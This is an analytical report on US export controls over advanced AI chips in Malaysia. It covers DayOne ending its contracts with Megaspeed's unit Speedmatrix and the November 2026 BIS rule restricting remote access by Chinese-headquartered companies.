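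Early in 2026, Indonesian police also raided Megaspeed's local unit at the request of the United States. They found unused racks and no Nvidia chips, according to a Hindustan Times headline reproduced by ChinaTechNews. The chips may have gone elsewhere, or Megaspeed may never have installed them, so the raid alone does not establish smuggling.

In November the United States added Megaspeed and several of its units, including Speedmatrix, to the Entity List. *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date as 23 November. The listing is an administrative decision that requires the government to have reasonable cause to believe a company threatens US security or foreign-policy interests. It is not a court's finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

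On 24 November DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end Speedmatrix's contracts. The same day, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysian operators were being advised not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed. DayOne told banks that it would complete the termination within 90 days, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). If the 90 days are counted from 24 November, the deadline is 22 February 2027.

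An Entity List designation does not directly bar a landlord from renting space to the listed company. But US export rules prohibit companies from storing, financing or servicing equipment they know was exported illegally. If any of Speedmatrix's chips had been exported illegally, DayOne and its banks could face legal trouble for continuing the lease.

DayOne acted about nine months after Bridge, and only after the United States had blacklisted its tenant. The date of Speedmatrix's lease is not public, so it is unclear how far this counts against DayOne. DayOne may have kept an existing tenant during the investigation, or accepted a Megaspeed unit after Bridge had removed the parent company.

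The account of DayOne's decision comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. DayOne did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs*, 2026). Bloomberg's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026) gives the location of the 18 MW only as Malaysia, so it was probably at Nusajaya or Kempas. The capacity does not show which, because 18 MW would fit easily at either.

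Wherever the space was, it could have held only a small part of Megaspeed's imports. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, 136,000 chips would need about 200 to 270 MW, but the DayOne and Bridge leases total 86 MW. Megaspeed may have rented space from other landlords, so the difference is not evidence that chips went to China.

### The shelved listing

DayOne first filed for a US listing on 11 August, according to The Star, and sought a valuation of $20 billion. By early December the listing was on hold. DayOne may try again in 2027, but it would first have to remove every link to Megaspeed to persuade investors to reconsider, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg.

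DayOne's listing was in difficulty before the blacklisting, and Megaspeed gave investors another reason to hold back. DayOne had hoped to raise up to $5 billion, but reports emerged on 21 October that it might cut this to between $2.5 billion and $3 billion or delay the sale. The market was already turning against data-centre companies. Firmus, an Australian company working with DayOne in Indonesia, had cancelled its listing on 9 October after investors questioned its valuation and debt.

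Losing Speedmatrix should cost DayOne little in rent. Speedmatrix's 18 MW is 2.7% of the capacity DayOne was billing for in June. At the company's average revenue per megawatt, that capacity would bring in roughly $28 million a year, out of more than $1 billion.

DayOne also has some time. In 2026 it raised $3.2 billion from investors and borrowed RM15 billion (about $3.6 billion) for Johor, together enough to pay for about a year of construction at the pace of the first half. But removing Speedmatrix will not make DayOne less dependent on ByteDance, a Chinese company that supplies more than two-thirds of its revenue and would be much harder to replace.

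## The US rule on Chinese use of chips in Malaysia

US officials have two concerns about AI chips in Malaysia. One is diversion, in which a supplier ships chips to Malaysia and someone later moves them to China without the licence that US law requires. The other is remote access, in which the chips stay in a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese company uses them over a network.

### The evidence for each concern

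No published report says that diverted chips were at Nusajaya Tech Park. The nearest connection is DayOne's tenant Speedmatrix, but Speedmatrix may not have rented space at Nusajaya, and the allegations concern the business of its parent, Megaspeed, as a whole.

There is more evidence for Malaysia in general. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore's government said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that it did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Customs data on Megaspeed's imports cover Malaysia and Indonesia together and don't show what happened to the chips after they arrived.

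The evidence for remote access at the park is indirect. ByteDance very likely rents space there, but the reported uses, video and online shopping, mostly need ordinary servers. The evidence for Malaysia as a whole is more direct. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had travelled to a Malaysian data centre to train AI models on about 300 rented servers containing Nvidia chips. The total amount of such computing in Malaysia is unknown, and BIS gave no figure for the amount involved when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

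### How the controls developed

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, as K&L Gates' *U.S. Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) describes. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. The aim was to stop them from setting up servers abroad to train AI models, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The extended requirement has been in force since November 2023.

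It still left Chinese companies free to rent computing power. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing this over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped most countries, including Malaysia, at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. That is less than a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates for DayOne's phase 2 alone, although companies with special authorisation could have exceeded the cap. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration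 announced that it would withdraw the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS issued guidance on preventing diversion the same day.

Malaysia introduced its own control on 14 July 2025. Anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country must have a permit and give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The control addresses diversion by giving Malaysia a legal basis for stopping chips at the border. It does not affect a Chinese company that uses chips inside a Malaysian data centre, because the chips do not leave the country.

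In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority, Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would extend export-control law to remote use of chips, but a House vote alone does not make it law. In the same week, BIS relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews licence applications for chips below a certain performance level, including Nvidia's H200.

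### What the November rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its own rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a restricted company. BIS will judge applications case by case.

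A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore restricted, but a Chinese citizen working for a Malaysian company is not. The rule also covers indirect access, so a provider cannot avoid it by selling through a reseller.

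The rule sets the threshold for a significant volume in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by their length in bits. A chip generally comes under the controls at a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), though chips with a lower TPP can be controlled too.

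Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. One H100-equivalent performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 TPP, so the threshold is about 750 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's estimates for phase 2, that many chips would need only 0.6 to 1.1 MW of IT power, so a Chinese customer could exceed the threshold using a small part of one building. If phase 2 holds the 584,000 H100-equivalents projected for October 2026, it has nearly 780 times the threshold amount.

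Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold, which also applies across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources and workloads as a single whole. A neocloud that ran one computing cluster across Nusajaya and Kempas would probably have to count both sites. Two unrelated tenants would not be linked just because both rent from DayOne.

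The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos on social media or products in an online shop. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose reported uses of DayOne's space are close to BIS's examples. Compliance is hard to check, however, because the chips that rank videos could train a language model at other times.

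Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from restricted countries. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a supplier cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask. A neocloud can investigate its own customers, but DayOne would probably have to require its tenants to identify their own customers.

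A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. The requirement for a licence also covers transfers within each country, so a tenant leaving Nusajaya could need one to pass its chips to another company in Malaysia.

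### When the rule took effect

News reports differed on when the rule would start and who had 90 days to comply. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences, and that the data-centre restrictions applied to sites in embargoed countries.

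The text of the rule contradicts both accounts. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, and covers data centres in any country. The 90-day period applies only to data centres that were providing significant computing power to restricted companies before that date. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". (DayOne's 90 days for ending Speedmatrix's contracts are unrelated.) New chip sales get no such period, although some shipments already in transit had a 30-day allowance.

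### Three halls on one campus

The rule's effect depends on who owns the chips and who uses them. The table applies the rule to three halls at a campus like DayOne's, assuming each contains advanced American AI chips. The rule does not cover halls with only ordinary servers.

| Tenant | New AI chips | AI chips already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-headquartered company | The supplier needs a licence, as it has since 2023 | Lawful use could continue under guidance from May 2026, but the 90-day requirement may now apply |
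| US cloud company | No Malaysia licence if the supplier reports the sale; a licence if the hall will serve restricted customers above the threshold | No change, unless the hall serves restricted customers above the threshold |
| Neocloud from a third country, with Chinese customers | The supplier needs a licence for Malaysia, and to serve the Chinese customers above the threshold | A licence by 17 February 2027 to continue an existing service above the threshold |

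The new rule changes little for a Chinese company buying chips. Its supplier already needed a licence, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains, and the recommender exemption does not appear to remove that requirement. An exporter could therefore still need a licence to sell ByteDance a chip for ranking videos, even though a neocloud could rent ByteDance the same chip for the same purpose.

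The legal status of its installed chips is harder to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance issued on 31 May that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had. But the November rule covers data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS could decide that this includes a landlord hosting a Chinese tenant's own servers. DayOne would be wise to settle the question with BIS before February. If the chips arrived without a required licence, neither the guidance nor the 90-day period would make them legal.

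The US cloud company is in the best position, because it can keep bringing chips into Malaysia without a country licence. That exception does not cover its choice of customers, so a company such as Oracle would need a licence for the change of use if it began renting 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese AI developer, even if the chips had been there for years. If the service began before 19 November, the company would have until February to get the licence.

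The neocloud has the most to lose. It needs a licence to bring in new chips even if it has no Chinese customers, and having them gives BIS a second reason to refuse. For chips already installed, it can apply for a licence, move its Chinese customers below the threshold or limit them to recommender systems. If it does none of these, BIS threatens its future supply of chips but does not order it to remove the ones it has, so a neocloud with no plans to expand might be tempted to carry on.

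Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also makes "contestable assertions" in the rule about whether some earlier remote-access arrangements were legal. A company that applies for a licence to carry on may therefore be disclosing past business that BIS considers a violation.

In all three cases, the party supplying or transferring the chips normally applies for the licence. For a later change of use, the rule also names the owner or operator of the data centre. At DayOne's campus, that could be the landlord or the tenant, and it is unclear which BIS would hold responsible.

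### The case for the rule

A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Johor almost as well as on chips in Shanghai. If the controls are meant to limit China's access to computing power, it makes little sense to block shipments of chips to China but let Chinese companies rent them abroad. BIS argues that restricted companies could use this computing power to develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

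There is a reasonable argument for not restricting rentals. A provider can cut off access to chips rented outside China, while chips exported to China can't be taken back. Renting also gives American companies and their allies some influence over Chinese developers. But cutting off access only prevents future use of the chips. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy the model to China and keep using it there.

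The January 2026 relaxation makes the policy look less consistent, because BIS may now approve sales of H200s to China while it restricts the rental of similar chips in Malaysia. The two policies are compatible in principle, since both require a licence that BIS reviews case by case, but their compatibility in practice depends on which applications it approves.

### Can BIS enforce it?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity to police the rule. Inspectors can check for diversion by counting the chips in a hall, but a count doesn't show who is using them, and a Chinese company could conceal its use by going through a customer registered elsewhere.

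The threshold makes the task somewhat easier, because BIS only needs to track customers using the equivalent of hundreds of H100s, and few companies can supply or pay for that much computing. BIS can also rely on landlords and banks to protect themselves, as Bridge Data Centres and its lenders did over Megaspeed. This pressure works best on companies that need more American chips or money, as DayOne does, and will do less to catch a small provider that is willing to lie.

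### How the government wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without first asking for public comment, as the 2018 export-control law allows. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's announcement, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan for *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

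The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which added to the impression of haste. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to that scandal, but the idea was older. The House had voted on the same issue ten months earlier, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that work on the rule was nearly complete.

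Companies can still ask BIS for changes until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises them to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Some will have to comply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

### Lost sales and Chinese chips

The chip industry's objections to the diffusion rule suggest how it is likely to view this one. When the diffusion rule came out in January 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned that the rule would hand markets to competitors. In its formal comments that April, the association accepted that export controls are an important tool for national security (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025), so its dispute with the government was over their scope and design.

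The November rule is narrower than the diffusion rule. It exempts recommender systems, which are a large commercial use of AI chips, and lets American cloud companies keep expanding in Malaysia. Some of the business that neoclouds lose could go to those companies, and Nvidia would then sell the same chips to a different buyer. Singaporean and Malaysian neoclouds would therefore lose more than Nvidia.

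Chinese developers who cannot rent American chips have more reason to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which would help those companies grow. This is a real drawback of the rule, but China was already building up its own chip industry, and Chinese developers would probably not have paid to rent Nvidia chips abroad if domestic chips had met all their needs. The rule may help Chinese chipmakers more over ten years than over two.

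A Malaysian data centre cannot easily switch to Chinese chips either. BIS warned in its May 2025 guidance that using some advanced Chinese chips could break US export law. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce that guidance might break Chinese law. An operator with Chinese tenants and American chips could therefore face legal risks from both governments. In the same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

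### Malaysia's position

The rule gives BIS, an American agency, a say over which customers may use computers in Malaysia. BIS also warns that it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that "tolerate evasion". Malaysia had no vote on these policies. The country licence treats every non-American buyer there as a diversion risk, including those with no connection to China.

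The United States responds that it is setting conditions on its own technology and that Malaysia may host data centres that use other chips. This argument is legally sound, but it leaves Johor little choice because the largest projects there depend on customers who want Nvidia hardware.

The Malaysian government has so far mostly cooperated. Its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked it to track every shipment of Nvidia chips, and the permit requirement followed in July. In November, Malaysian operators received advice to cut ties with Megaspeed and other blacklisted firms. This also followed Washington's lead, but it covers only named companies. ByteDance is not among those reported, and Malaysia has much more to lose from turning away a customer of that size than from giving up Megaspeed.
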